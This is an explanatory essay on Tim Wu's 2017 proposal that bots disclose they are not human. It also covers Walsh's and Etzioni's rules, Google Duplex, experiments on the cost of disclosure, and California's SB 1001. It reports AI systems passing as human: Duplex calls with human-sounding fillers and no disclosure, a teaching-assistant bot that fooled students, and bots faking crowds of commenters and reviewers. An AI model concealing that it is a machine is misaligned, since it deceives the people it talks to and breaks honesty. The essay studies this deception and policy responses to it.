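# Tim Wu's "Blade Runner" law: the 2017 proposal that bots must say they are not human

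## What Tim Wu proposed in July 2017, and why

In "Please Prove You're Not a Robot", an op-ed published in The New York Times on 15 July 2017, the American law professor Tim Wu proposed a "Blade Runner" law against deploying a program that hides its identity to pose as a human. He also proposed requiring automated programs to say that they are robots. Wu teaches at Columbia and, as Jasen noted in *5 Questions* (2017), is perhaps best known for coining the term "net neutrality", the idea that internet providers should treat all data equally. His proposal targets bots, which are programs that act or communicate through an account, a chat window or a telephone line without a person producing each message. A bot can be as simple as a script that fills in the same web form ten thousand times.

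The name comes from Ridley Scott's film of 1982. In *Blade Runner* a company manufactures replicants, artificial humans who look exactly like natural ones, and after a mutiny on another planet the authorities ban them from Earth. Police officers, the blade runners of the title, hunt down those who come back. To expose a replicant, an examiner asks a series of upsetting questions and watches the eye for involuntary signs of emotion. Wu's law would be milder than the film's, since bots could stay on the internet as long as they did not pass as people. Real websites already have an examiner of a sort in the CAPTCHA, short for "completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart": a small puzzle, such as a line of distorted letters to type out, that a visitor must solve before going further. (Alan Turing's test, from a paper of 1950, asks whether a machine can pass for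 a human in conversation.)

### The argument

Wu bases his case on the assumption, common to elections, public consultations and open markets, that the participants are people. People take numbers seriously in these settings because they trust that a crowd has some wisdom or, failing that, some legitimacy. Officials who receive a million letters infer that many citizens care, just as a shopper who finds four hundred good reviews infers that many customers were pleased.

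Programs and scripts make the inference unreliable because they let one person imitate thousands. What Wu called an impersonation bot has no body or mind and needs only enough details to pass as a person: a name, perhaps a picture, a credit card number and, where a form requires them, a profession, a birthday and a home address.

Wu gave his main examples near the top of the op-ed. Gorwa (2017) reposted those paragraphs in *Please Prove You're Not a Robot* on the website of the Oxford Internet Institute, whose research Wu had used. Wu wrote that bots did "much and maybe most" of the ticket buying for popular Broadway shows, making millions for the middlemen behind them. Twitter bots did most of the work of trying to make #MacronLeaks a scandal during the French presidential election. In the spring of 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comment on its plan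 to revoke the net neutrality rules, someone filed comments against the rules under the stolen identities of hundreds of thousands of people. Wu added that bots were already giving products five-star reviews, and he expected rivals to use them for sabotage. He also expected bots to pose as small donors to evade campaign finance limits, and eventually to attack voting itself.

The election evidence is the weakest of these. Wu quoted Philip Howard, who ran a project on computational propaganda at Oxford and found that people in Michigan shared "junk news" as widely as professional news just before the November 2016 presidential election. That finding doesn't show how much of the junk news bots spread. Wu was more careful in his September 2017 essay *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, where he wrote that Howard's group believed bots had helped spread it. The same essay describes how the Chinese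 government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, but it pays as many as two million people to post them, so a law about bots wouldn't apply.

Wu wanted the state to go on the offensive against the people who deploy bots. Until then, he observed, society had left the problem to the technology industry, which had mostly built CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA does not deter anyone, because a bot's owner loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. It also rewards whoever can beat it, since a ticket reseller whose software gets through has fewer rivals for the seats. Companies such as Facebook and Twitter also lack a serious financial reason to remove fake users. Twitter estimated that at least 27 million of its accounts were probably fake, researchers put the number closer to 48 million, and Wu thought the company did little about it. He borrowed a label for impersonation bots from the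 old law of piracy, *hostis humani generis*, "enemies of mankind".

### What he asked for, and what he left open

Wu's proposal takes up only a few sentences. He wanted the law to forbid anyone to deploy a program that "hides its real identity to pose as a human", and to require automated processes to state "I am a robot". He also wanted better detection, to find the people behind the bots and perhaps to let national security agencies strike back at attackers overseas. He thought private parties could also be deputized to hunt down bad bots.

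Read literally, the disclosure duty is broader than the ban. The ban applies only to programs that conceal what they are and pose as a person. An airline's automatic email about a delayed flight does neither, but the duty would require it to identify itself as a robot because it comes from an automated process. Wu did not say whether he meant the duty to cover only impostors or most software that sends messages.

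Wu also did not define posing. An account with a human name and a photograph of a face plainly poses as human. It is less clear whether the same is true of an account with no picture that posts headlines every hour, or one that a person runs by day and a script runs by night. People are likely to mistake some bots for humans and some humans for bots. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that people have already flagged accounts run entirely by humans as bots, both by accident and out of malice.

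The verb "deploy" leaves it unclear who would be liable. It could be the programmer, the contractor who runs the software or the client who pays for the result. Wu also did not say what the penalty would be.

Offenders abroad are the hardest case, and the piracy analogy is weaker here than it seems. Any state that captures a pirate may try him, whatever his nationality, because he commits his crime on the high seas, outside every state's territory. The owner of a bot network is in a particular country, and Wu counted nation-states among those who direct such networks. A government that runs bots will not hand over its operators, so the only remaining response is the counterattack, which has nothing to do with disclosure.

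### The remedy set against his own examples

A ticket bot loads a sales page, gets past the CAPTCHA and buys, without ever communicating with the fan who loses the seat. Ticket bots usually worked by defeating the limits that venues set on how many tickets one buyer can purchase, as Alabama Public Radio's *Bots-B-Gone?* (2016) explained. Congress legislated on them seven months before Wu wrote. The U.S. Congress' *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016), or BOTS Act, makes it unlawful to circumvent a security measure or access control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce its purchasing limits or keep its queue in order. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues with room for more than 200 people. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and state attorneys general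 can sue for injunctions and damages.

The Act refers to bots only in its acronym, and it also applies to a person who gets around the same controls by hand. Congress targeted the conduct that causes the harm. A disclosure requirement alone would not prevent that conduct, because a bot could identify itself and still buy five hundred seats, leaving fans no better off.

Wu was writing while the FCC was still taking comments on net neutrality, and the fakery turned out to be larger and less one-sided than he knew. In May 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, published an investigation which found that nearly 18 million of more than 22 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press in *New York Attorney General*. Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, to give the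 FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. But a 19-year-old in California had submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules, and a source the office could not identify had submitted another 1.6 million on the same side. The fake comments for net neutrality, Wu's own cause, therefore outnumbered those against it.

The two sides also cheated in different ways. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the industry's contractors were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but instead fabricated responses under the names of real consumers. Arbel adds that one contractor copied names from data stolen in a breach and posted online. The student used automated software and made up the names.

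The contractors could face legal action even without a "Blade Runner" law, and three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices. The broadband companies paid nothing, because the office found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud and concluded that they had not broken New York law. The word "deploy" would leave the same gap in a rule requiring bots to identify themselves, unless the legislature also decided how much a client has to know to be liable. According to Axios, the investigators recommended technical barriers against automated bulk submissions, accountability for advocacy groups and their vendors, proof of consent, and stronger laws against deceptive comments.

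A decent reply on Wu's behalf is that a CAPTCHA tests whether a user is human, so using software to solve one amounts to a false claim to be human. If the law required bots to identify themselves, ticket sellers could turn them away. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a program had passed as a person, not which purchasing limit it broke or whose name it stole. The student's 7.7 million comments are the best example. He invented the names, so there was no victim of identity theft, but Wu's ban would clearly cover what he did. The duty to disclose would exist so that breaking it is an offence, even though nobody expects fraudsters to label their forged comments. American tax law similarly requires criminals to declare their takings.

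This reply still depends on catching someone, and four years after the event New York's investigators had not traced the 1.6 million. The remedy fits best with programs that address people and gain by being mistaken for a person. A five-star review or a propaganda account persuades no one if it says "I am a robot." Google's telephone assistant Duplex, which raised the question again in May 2018, spoke to people directly, unlike ticket bots.

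### Walsh's red flag and Etzioni's second rule

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, proposed a similar law before Wu, in October 2015. He also cited *Blade Runner*, as one of several films in which people mistake an AI for a human. *Turing's Red Flag* (Walsh, 2015) models the law on the British Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Under Walsh's "Turing Red Flag law", designers should build an autonomous system so that people are unlikely to mistake it for anything else, and the system should "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent".

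Walsh's rule is much wider than Wu's ban. It applies regardless of motive, and he wanted it to cover accidental confusion as well as deceit. It would apply to self-driving cars, which might carry special plates or a magenta light, to Apple's assistant Siri, which gave a joking reply when he asked whether it was a computer, and to bots at online poker tables. Walsh deliberately included other machines in the phrase "another agent", so that a bot sent to haggle over a car would be told whether it was dealing with a person or the dealer's bot. Under that wording, a ticket bot would have to declare itself to the box office's software. Wu's argument depends on this kind of disclosure, but his op-ed does not spell it out. Walsh also admitted drawbacks that Wu did not discuss: a machine that pretends to be human might make better interactive fiction, or even a better companion for the elderly. He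 accepted that society might repeal the law once people had got used to such systems, as Britain dropped the red flag in 1896.

Almost seven weeks after Wu's op-ed, the same newspaper carried a third version. Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, offered three rules, the second of which was that an AI system "must clearly disclose that it is not human". Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. One of his examples was a benign bot, Jill Watson, which worked as a teaching assistant on an online course at Georgia Tech in 2016 and fooled the students. It had not attacked commerce or democracy, but Etzioni thought the students were entitled to know. His rule is broader than Wu's ban because it doesn't require concealment, but narrower because it applies only to AI systems, and a script that pastes names into a comment form hardly counts as one.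 Etzioni's first rule would do more against the harms that worried Wu. It subjects an AI system to every law that binds its human operator, so that "My A.I. did it" is no excuse.

### Wu's later statements

Wu kept returning to the subject that autumn, but he changed the duty he proposed. In the September essay, he proposed making the major platforms public trustees with a duty to police fake users and "remove propaganda robots", which would move the burden from the person who deploys a bot to the company that hosts it. He conceded that laws against flooding public debate raise harder constitutional questions than laws against threats. In October, in *How Twitter Killed the First Amendment*, Wu (2017) asked for "more aggressive anti-bot laws" against the impersonation of humans for propaganda. This tied the offence to a purpose, as California's SB 1001 would do a year later. He also sounded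 surer about the constitution by then, writing that no defensible tradition of free speech holds that social media bots deserve its protection.

In November 2023, after President Biden's executive order on AI, Wu published another essay in The New York Times, which also ran in Minnesota's Star Tribune as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023). He urged Congress to protect the public against "human impersonation" and to worry less about speculative dangers. He still listed fake reviews and fake accounts, but he now put faked nude images of schoolgirls and a cloned voice that helped thieves steal $35 million first. These fakes imitate particular people, and requiring a machine to say "I am a robot" would not address them. He singled out a standard for watermarking as urgent, which would put the mark on the picture or recording itself. He did not revive the "Blade Runner" law for chatbots,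 and he thought that large language models such as ChatGPT might end up as "the Hula Hoop of the AI age".

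## Google Duplex in 2018 and the case for disclosure on the telephone

On 8 May 2018, almost ten months after Wu's op-ed, Google announced Duplex, a system that telephones a business and makes a booking by talking to whoever answers. Google played recordings of Duplex's calls at I/O, its annual developer conference. In one, Duplex booked a hair salon appointment, and in another it called a restaurant about a table for four. It did not say it was a machine, and the people who answered did not seem to suspect it. One of them asked it "What's up, man?" and called it "sir", according to the NZ Herald.

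### How Duplex worked, and why it said "um"

Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained the engineering in *Google Duplex*, published on Google's research blog the same day. Speech recognition software turned the other person's words into text. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, then worked out a reply from the text, features of the audio, the earlier conversation and the details of the booking. It needed the context because "Ok for 4" can mean four people or four o'clock. A speech synthesizer read the reply aloud.

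Google trained Duplex's network on anonymized telephone conversations. The system could handle only a few kinds of call: restaurant reservations, hair appointments and questions about holiday opening hours. Each task needed its own training, during which experienced operators monitored live calls and corrected the system. When Duplex detected that a booking was too complicated, it passed the call to a human operator. Duplex would probably have failed Turing's test within a minute, because the examiner can raise any subject. It could still fool receptionists, who had no reason to change the subject while taking a booking.

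The engineers said the "hmm"s and "uh"s smoothed the joins between mismatched pieces of recorded speech and covered pauses while the software was still processing, much as people make these sounds while thinking. Users in Google's studies found conversations with these sounds more familiar and natural. People expect an instant answer to a simple "hello?", so Duplex sometimes skipped the neural network and gave a more hesitant reply in less than a tenth of a second.

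Critics objected to these sounds more than to anything else in the recordings. Fortune (2018) quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called the demonstration "horrifying" because Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person on the line. An "um" adds no information about the booking, so people can easily take it as proof that Google meant to fool the restaurant. The engineers are right that software needs some way to signal that it is still working, but this only partly answers the criticism, because a soft tone would also have done that and Google chose a sound that people associate with humans.

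### What Google promised and what it released

In the blog post, Google called transparency "a key part" of the service but promised only to be clear about the intent of the call. Matias told CNET that Duplex would "likely" tell people they were talking to an AI. On 10 May, after two days of criticism, Google said that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in" and that the audience at I/O had seen an early demo. BuzzFeed News noted in *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls* that the company did not explain how the disclosure would work.

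Google largely kept the promise. In *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (The New York Times, 2019), reporters tried the service at more than a dozen restaurants near San Francisco and secured four reservations. The caller ID at one restaurant read "Google Assistant". In the one booking the software made by itself, it introduced itself as Google's automated booking service, then used pauses and "um"s. When the manager asked whether there would be any children, it replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure.

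People made the other three calls. Google told the newspaper that a human started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so the software completed about 64% of calls alone. The human callers disclosed less than the software did. The Verge (2018) reported that Google thought it enough for them to say they were calling "from Google". One of them, a man with an Irish accent, had to deny being a robot, and the waiter who took the call still thought afterwards that he had heard a remarkable machine. The restaurants knew about the test in advance, which made suspicion more likely. Even so, the waiter's mistake shows a limit of any disclosure duty that applies only to machines. Listeners can take silence as a sign of a human caller only if nearly every bot complies.

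Duplex is still in use. In November 2025 Google introduced "Let Google Call", which telephones nearby shops to ask about stock, prices and promotions. Srinivasan (2025), in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, wrote that it runs on Duplex, upgraded with Gemini, Google's family of large language models. According to *Google is rolling out conversational shopping—and ads—in AI Mode search*, the software identifies itself as a robot and calls only during business hours, and shops can opt out. Google's instructions, updated in July 2026, still listed the feature as available in the United States (Google, 2025).

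### A different complaint from Wu's

Wu had in mind fraudsters and propagandists who use programs to pass for a crowd. Duplex came from one of the best-known companies in the world, and each call was an honest booking for a real customer, so the calls did not make demand look larger than it was. On a natural reading, Wu's proposed ban would still have covered the recorded calls, but his reason for it did not apply to them. Critics in 2018 complained that Google had deceived the person who picked up the phone.

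The person who answered a Duplex call had not agreed to talk to a machine, and could not refuse without knowing it was one. In *Google's lifelike new assistant opens up a creepy Pandora's box*, Etzioni and Schoenick argued that people have a right to know whether they are giving their time, thoughts and feelings to a person or a bot. Their argument extends the disclosure rule Etzioni proposed in 2017, and it applies even if the person deceived loses nothing.

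Disclosure also lets the person who answers the phone decide how far to trust the caller. The ethicist Jacob Metcalf, interviewed for Marketplace's *Should a machine have to tell you if it's a machine?* (2018), said that a conversation about a reservation creates social expectations. He wondered whether customers who had never spoken to the restaurant would feel freer not to turn up, at the restaurant's expense. If so, a manager would want to know which bookings a machine had made, so as to confirm them. Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford, worried that Duplex would make it seem normal for machines to pass as people, which would help those who use the same technology to extract information by phone.

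The call also takes up a worker's time while saving the customer's. Grevatt (2018), in *Google's Duplex and Deception through Power and Dignity*, compared the booking calls with Call Screen, a later feature that uses Duplex to answer calls from unknown numbers for the user. Call Screen identified itself from the start, and the press received it much more warmly. Grevatt attributed the difference partly to disclosure and partly to power, since booking calls go to service workers, who are often badly paid. Disclosure would end the deception but do little to reduce the burden on workers, because an employer can still order staff to stay on the line. That burden may be growing. Invoca (2025), a company that sells call-tracking software, recorded four times as many pricing calls from Google's AI in November 2025 as in October. Businesses missed 26% of them, though Invoca gave no comparable figure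 for human callers.

On the other side, it is hard to name anything the salon or the restaurant lost. Each got a customer for no more trouble than an ordinary call. With disclosure, they might have lost the booking if the person answering had hung up, and Google had an obvious interest in preventing that. The people with the most to lose from hang-ups are those who cannot easily phone for themselves. Leviathan and Matias mentioned users who are hard of hearing or do not speak the local language, and Metcalf added people who struggle to speak clearly or find such calls distressing. Disclosure hurts them only if businesses refuse the calls, so this objection depends on how people react when told that the caller is a machine.

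Wu's concern about scale came up once, when Madeline Lamo, who studied robots and free speech at the University of Washington, observed that Duplex would let consumers make their own robocalls. She imagined someone reserving fifty tables to resell them. As with ticket bots, disclosure alone would not prevent the damage. Google's response was to limit how many calls one user could make and one business could receive each day, which suits the problem better than disclosure does.

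### Who used Wu's phrase in 2018

The NZ Herald's report, published before Google's statement of 10 May, described Wu's "Blade Runner" laws as a way to stop companies from deploying "human-copying machines that hide their true identity", though Wu had not limited his proposal to companies. Etzioni and Schoenick also argued for disclosure but credited Toby Walsh instead. In BuzzFeed News, the law professor Ryan Calo and Lamo started from Duplex to argue against blanket disclosure, and quoted Etzioni's rule.

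By autumn 2018, some people were calling California's bot bill, SB 1001, a "Blade Runner law". On 25 September the media scholar Taylor Owen told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a "so-called Blade Runner law" in California would force all automated accounts to identify themselves (openparliament.ca, 2018). Legislators had already narrowed the bill to commercial and electoral messages, so Owen's description fitted Wu's proposal better than the bill. The governor signed it on 28 September. On 3 October the law firm WilmerHale told clients, in *California Enacts Nation's First Anti-Bot Law*, that "some" had dubbed it a "Blade Runner law". Neither Owen nor WilmerHale mentioned Wu, and nothing in these texts shows that he influenced Google or the legislature. The film is an obvious reference for the subject, and Walsh had used it two years before Wu did.

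### What disclosure costs

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson predicted in the NZ Herald's report that bots with a recognizable voice or style would be no less efficient, and probably more so. Two experiments published in 2019 suggested the opposite.

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. Bots that did not disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, which would put those bots slightly below the inexperienced workers. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script was the same. Disclosing later in the call reduced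 the loss in sales. Undisclosed bots may not match skilled workers at harder tasks. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found AI callers substantially worse than humans at persuading borrowers to repay overdue debts.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues cited Duplex as a motive for their work, though they had collected their data between December 2017 and January 2018, before Google demonstrated Duplex publicly. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each participant played against a human or a learning algorithm. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misinformed the rest, so that they could separate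 the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants were told.

Across all players, regardless of what they believed about their partner, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, enough to erase the algorithm's advantage. This gap was not significant in the first round, but it was by the second, and it did not close with experience. Telling another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot like a human did not close it either. The algorithm may have contributed to the gap, because it lowered its expectations when players betrayed it and then became less likely to seek mutual cooperation.

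*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), the closest recent test to Duplex, found a smaller negative effect from disclosure. The test involved a Chinese freight platform whose voice bot telephones truck drivers to offer them loads. Among 11,000 drivers, disclosure at the start of the call lowered the chance of a response by about 11 percentage points. It made no measurable difference to the share who were inclined to accept the load, according to the full results in the online appendix. Drivers want loads as restaurants want guests, which may be why they minded less than people receiving a sales pitch. The disclosure was also fairly weak, because the bot introduced itself as an "AI customer service" and then, a line later, as "the dispatcher".

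Xu and colleagues also tested the sounds that had outraged Duplex's critics. A bot that disclosed its identity and used fillers and interjections got as many responses as a bot that did neither, and it raised the share of drivers inclined to accept by 15 percentage points. An "um" can therefore make a machine easier to talk to even after it discloses that it is one. This supports Google's engineers on the use of such sounds, but not on the failure to disclose in the recordings.

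Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report a contrary result in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults chat in writing with a bot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that the bot was an AI. When participants were also shown the bot's instructions and its purpose of persuading them, support rose by only 6.3 points. But 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the AI notice alone gave them almost no new information. The result is evidence against identity labels as a defence against open persuasion by chatbots, but it has little bearing on a telephone call in which the listener is deceived.

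Voluntary disclosure is hard to sustain when it does inform people. Suppose two firms sell the same product with the same bot. If Luo's figure applies, the firm that discloses at the start of the call loses four-fifths of its sales, which gives its rival a strong reason not to disclose. The disclosing firm could still compete if customers assumed that callers who didn't disclose were probably bots, but they do not seem to. Petrova (2026), reporting on a study of social games for the psychology news site PsyPost, wrote that people who are unsure whether an AI is making the decisions behave normally. Google could disclose more easily than an obscure telemarketer can, because its calls brought businesses customers and the technology press was watching.

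A legal duty to disclose would, if enforced, remove the advantage of rivals whose bots stay silent, but bots would still be at a disadvantage against human callers. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the call. A customer who buys less from a salesman may be better off, whereas players in the cooperation game earned more when they cooperated more, so their distrust of bots hurt them too. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore asked whether people might agree in advance to let machines pass as human in some settings, much as orchestras audition musicians behind a screen. People would have to agree to this as a general policy, because a bot that asked permission during a call would reveal itself by asking. A legislature that prefers disclosure must also specify when the bot has to disclose, because sellers would otherwise wait until late in the call, when disclosure hurts sales least.

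## California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001: drafting, text and free-speech objections

California legislators were already considering a bot bill when Google demonstrated Duplex in May 2018. Robert Hertzberg, a Democratic state senator from Los Angeles, had described his plan three months earlier in Capital Public Radio's *California lawmaker hopes bot bill sheds light on fake social media accounts* (2018). He wanted to expose accounts that posed as people rather than ban bots, and he cited the 2016 presidential election as an example of the harm they did. The bill he introduced on 5 February was a placeholder about retailers returning wine, and he put in the bot provisions on 14 March.

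Russian interference in that election was a main motive. In *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group whose political arm sponsored the bill, pointed to the "destructive role" of unlabeled Russian bots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), a staff analysis for a hearing on 24 April, cites an Oxford study in which highly automated accounts produced close to 18% of Twitter traffic about the election. It also describes Devumi, which sold fake followers from a stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts. At least 55,000 of these used the names, pictures and other details of real people.

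Neither this analysis nor the staff analyses for the final floor votes cite Wu. Common Sense Media called the accounts "impersonator bots", which is close to Wu's term, and the committee's staff drew on Oxford's research into computational propaganda, as Wu had. These parallels are too slight to show that he influenced the bill.

### From a broad ban to a narrow one

The March text was close to Wu's ban. It defined a bot as software that mimicked a person so well that a reasonable person could not tell. It prohibited using an undisclosed bot to communicate with Californians online, on any subject, with the intention of misleading them. The disclosure had to be in larger or contrasting type in written messages, spoken at the beginning of audio messages, and on screen for at least four seconds in videos. Websites with 50 million or more monthly visitors in the United States had to let users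 report suspected bots, investigate each report and decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove the account, and send regular reports to the state's Attorney General.

Hertzberg amended the bill four more times. CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018) reproduces each version.

| Amendment | What it removed | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | The reasonable-person wording in the definition of a bot | A presumption that anyone who did not disclose a bot meant to mislead; an exemption for businesses whose customers had opted in |
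| 25 May | That presumption; the 50 million threshold; automated accounts that did not mimic a person; regular reports to the Attorney General | A presumption of innocence for anyone who disclosed; reports on request |
| 21 June | All the platforms' duties; the rules on the form of disclosure; the opt-in exemption | The requirements of deceit about content and of a sale or a vote; disclosure as a complete defence |
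| 24 August | The requirement that a bot mimic a person's account "on an online platform" | The requirement that "all or substantially all" of the account's activity be automated; the figure of 10 million visitors; a starting date |

The June amendments changed the bill most. They met the main objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2018), a civil liberties group in San Francisco that had opposed the bill since April. A coalition of business and technology groups also dropped its opposition, according to an Assembly committee's analysis, although the Senate's final analysis listed the same groups as opponents again. Hertzberg still wanted platforms to have duties. When Eaves (2018), in *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot*, asked him whether platforms would need systems for finding undisclosed bots, he replied that he wanted this because it "would make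 it meaningful", and that lobbyists for Twitter and Facebook were fighting him over it.

Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the final bill as too weak. It argued that most fraudulent accounts are run mainly by people, such as someone whose full-time job is running a hundred of them. It wanted the law to target artificial amplification instead, because a law about automation would miss these accounts. The same criticism applies to Wu's proposal, which also covers only programs posing as humans. Consumers Union's letter came on 30 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill by 64 votes to 14. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, the governor signed the bill on 28 September, and the law took effect on 1 July 2019.

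### What section 17941 forbids

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a prosecutor must prove that a person used a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California, intending to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The prosecutor must also prove that the purpose was to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale of goods or services or to influence a vote in an election.

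The law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An account on which a human regularly takes over may fall outside the definition. The lawyer Richard Schwartz made this point about customer service in *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, written for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers. The wording is also careless. Because the law counts corporations as persons, a company could argue that its bot's posts are the result of a person, the company itself. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading, because it would exempt nearly every commercial bot.

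"Online" covers any public-facing website or application, whatever its size. The law applies only if the person the bot communicates with is in California. The bot's user can be elsewhere, though Hertzberg acknowledged that the state's jurisdiction ends at its borders.

The law applies to bots on platforms of any size, although some guides limit it to platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors in the United States. Schwartz concluded from this supposed limit that the law did not cover bots on retail websites, and EFF made the same mistake after the governor signed the bill. The enacted text uses the figure only to define "online platform", a term that otherwise appears only in a clause exempting the service providers of such platforms, including web hosts, from any duty. The June version of the bill defined a bot as an account "on an online platform", with no minimum size for the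 platform. In August Hertzberg deleted those words from the definition of a bot and, in the same amendment, added the 10 million figure to the definition of a platform. Combining the new figure with the old definition of a bot would produce the limit those guides describe.

The two requirements about the user's state of mind narrow the law far more. A user may lawfully hide that an account is a bot unless they do so to deceive people about what the bot tells them. Assembly staff restated the rule this way in their floor analysis and described its purposes as "related to commercial and political fraud".

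Disclosure is a complete defence if it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people. The law does not specify when disclosure must come, because the June amendments deleted the rule about the beginning of an audio message, so a seller could try to delay it. Schwartz thought a label in a social media account's name or biography would probably be enough. Hertzberg's demonstration account, @Bot_Hertzberg, put "I AM A BOT" in its biography, where someone who saw only one post would miss it. The defence applies only to this law, so someone who discloses a bot but uses it to lie about a product is still liable for false advertising.

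### Four cases

The Duplex calls that Google played in 2018 would probably have been lawful under SB 1001. A restaurant answering its telephone is not obviously online, even if the customer started the call from an app. The bookings were also genuine, so Google was not hiding the machine to deceive anyone about the content of the call. Consumers Union named Duplex as an example of what the bill would cover, but it considered only how automated the system was. Wu's proposed ban does not require deception about content and would have covered the calls.

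Suppose next that a shop gives its chatbot the name Anna and a photograph of a woman, and that the bot answers every question about sizes and delivery truthfully. The shop wants customers to think Anna is a person and to buy something, but it does not mean to deceive them about the content of its messages, unless a court treats the false name as content. On that reading, every bot that posed as a human would meet the content requirement, which would then add almost nothing. Hertzberg was not aiming at such bots. He told Eaves that people know a bot answering questions on a web page is artificial, though customers are much less likely to know this about Anna. Wu's ban would apply to Anna, and his duty to disclose would apply even if the bot had no name or face.

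A bot that praises a candidate comes closer to breaking the law. If the bot poses as a nurse from Fresno and says the candidate saved her hospital, its user is deceiving voters about the content of the message as well as who is speaking. If it posts only that the candidate would make a great governor, nothing in the post is false. A thousand such accounts would mislead voters about how many people support the candidate, which is the harm that worried Wu, but that number is probably not part of the content of any one message. EFF summarized the enacted law as requiring labels on all bots used to influence a vote, which would cover the plain praise too, but the law's text is clear only about the nurse. Wu's ban would cover any of these accounts that posed as a person.

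Hertzberg's most important example was political. He told Eaves that hundreds of bots had appeared within hours of the Parkland school shooting in February 2018 to incite people on both sides of the gun debate. SB 1001 does not apply to a fake account that spreads a false rumour about a shooting unless the user means to influence an election or sell something. Wu's ban would apply if a program ran the account and posed as a person. SB 1001 also does not cover the forged comments on net neutrality, because an FCC decision is not an election. Of Wu's examples, the law fits fake reviews best, because an automated account posing as a satisfied customer can meet every condition for the law to apply.

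### The free-speech objections

The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that silence it. In a letter of 21 May 2018, EFF argued that the spring version of the bill would fail even intermediate scrutiny. That standard requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a significant government interest and to leave speakers other good ways to convey their message.

EFF's main objection was that the bill was poorly matched to the harm it was meant to address. In its blog post on Duplex and the bill, EFF asked why it should matter whether a bot or a human was speaking. It accepted that this matters in elections, where someone can use bots to fake a consensus. But it did not think that mistaking a bot for a human was in itself a harm that could justify the law. Etzioni and other critics of Duplex disagreed, because they objected to the deception itself.

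Artistic bots show the poor fit most clearly. EFF cited an account that posted poetry without saying it was a bot, and another that drew argumentative people into quarrels with a machine. If a work depends on the audience not knowing whether a human is posting, a label spoils it, and the artist has no other way to achieve the effect. EFF took this point from Lamo and Calo's early paper *Regulating Bot Speech*, which also warned that disclosure laws could unmask anonymous speakers and give private companies and other governments a framework for censorship.

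Lamo and Calo acknowledged that the label itself does not name anyone. Enforcement could still threaten anonymity, because a person accused of being a bot may have to reveal their identity to prove otherwise. This fear was reasonable in 2018, because a rival California bill, AB 1950, would have required social networks to link every automated account to a natural person. Hertzberg replied that people had a right to hide their names when they published *The Federalist Papers*, but that nobody has a right to present a computer as a friend down the street. This is a good defence of the label, but it does not address what investigators might demand from a human reported as a bot.

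The 72-hour rule made such reports serious. Platforms guess whether an account is automated from clues such as its internet address, mouse movements and keystroke timing. EFF pointed out that these clues can lead platforms to mistake people for bots if they use privacy tools or dictate their posts because of a disability. Hostile users could also report their opponents as bots. EFF compared the rule to federal copyright law, under which platforms often avoid legal risk by removing material without checking the complaint. Labelling a person's account as a bot would do less damage than deleting it, but readers would still discount what that person wrote.

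The June amendments eliminated the reporting system, which removed most of the danger to human users. The law applies only where a sale or a vote is involved, so most artistic bots are protected, and EFF called the outcome "a crucial victory". Some risk to anonymity remains, because a prosecutor who has to prove intent must first find out who runs the account. The law also regulates political speech, which courts protect most strongly. Assembly staff admitted that this was "precarious" but thought the narrower bill had a better chance of surviving a challenge.

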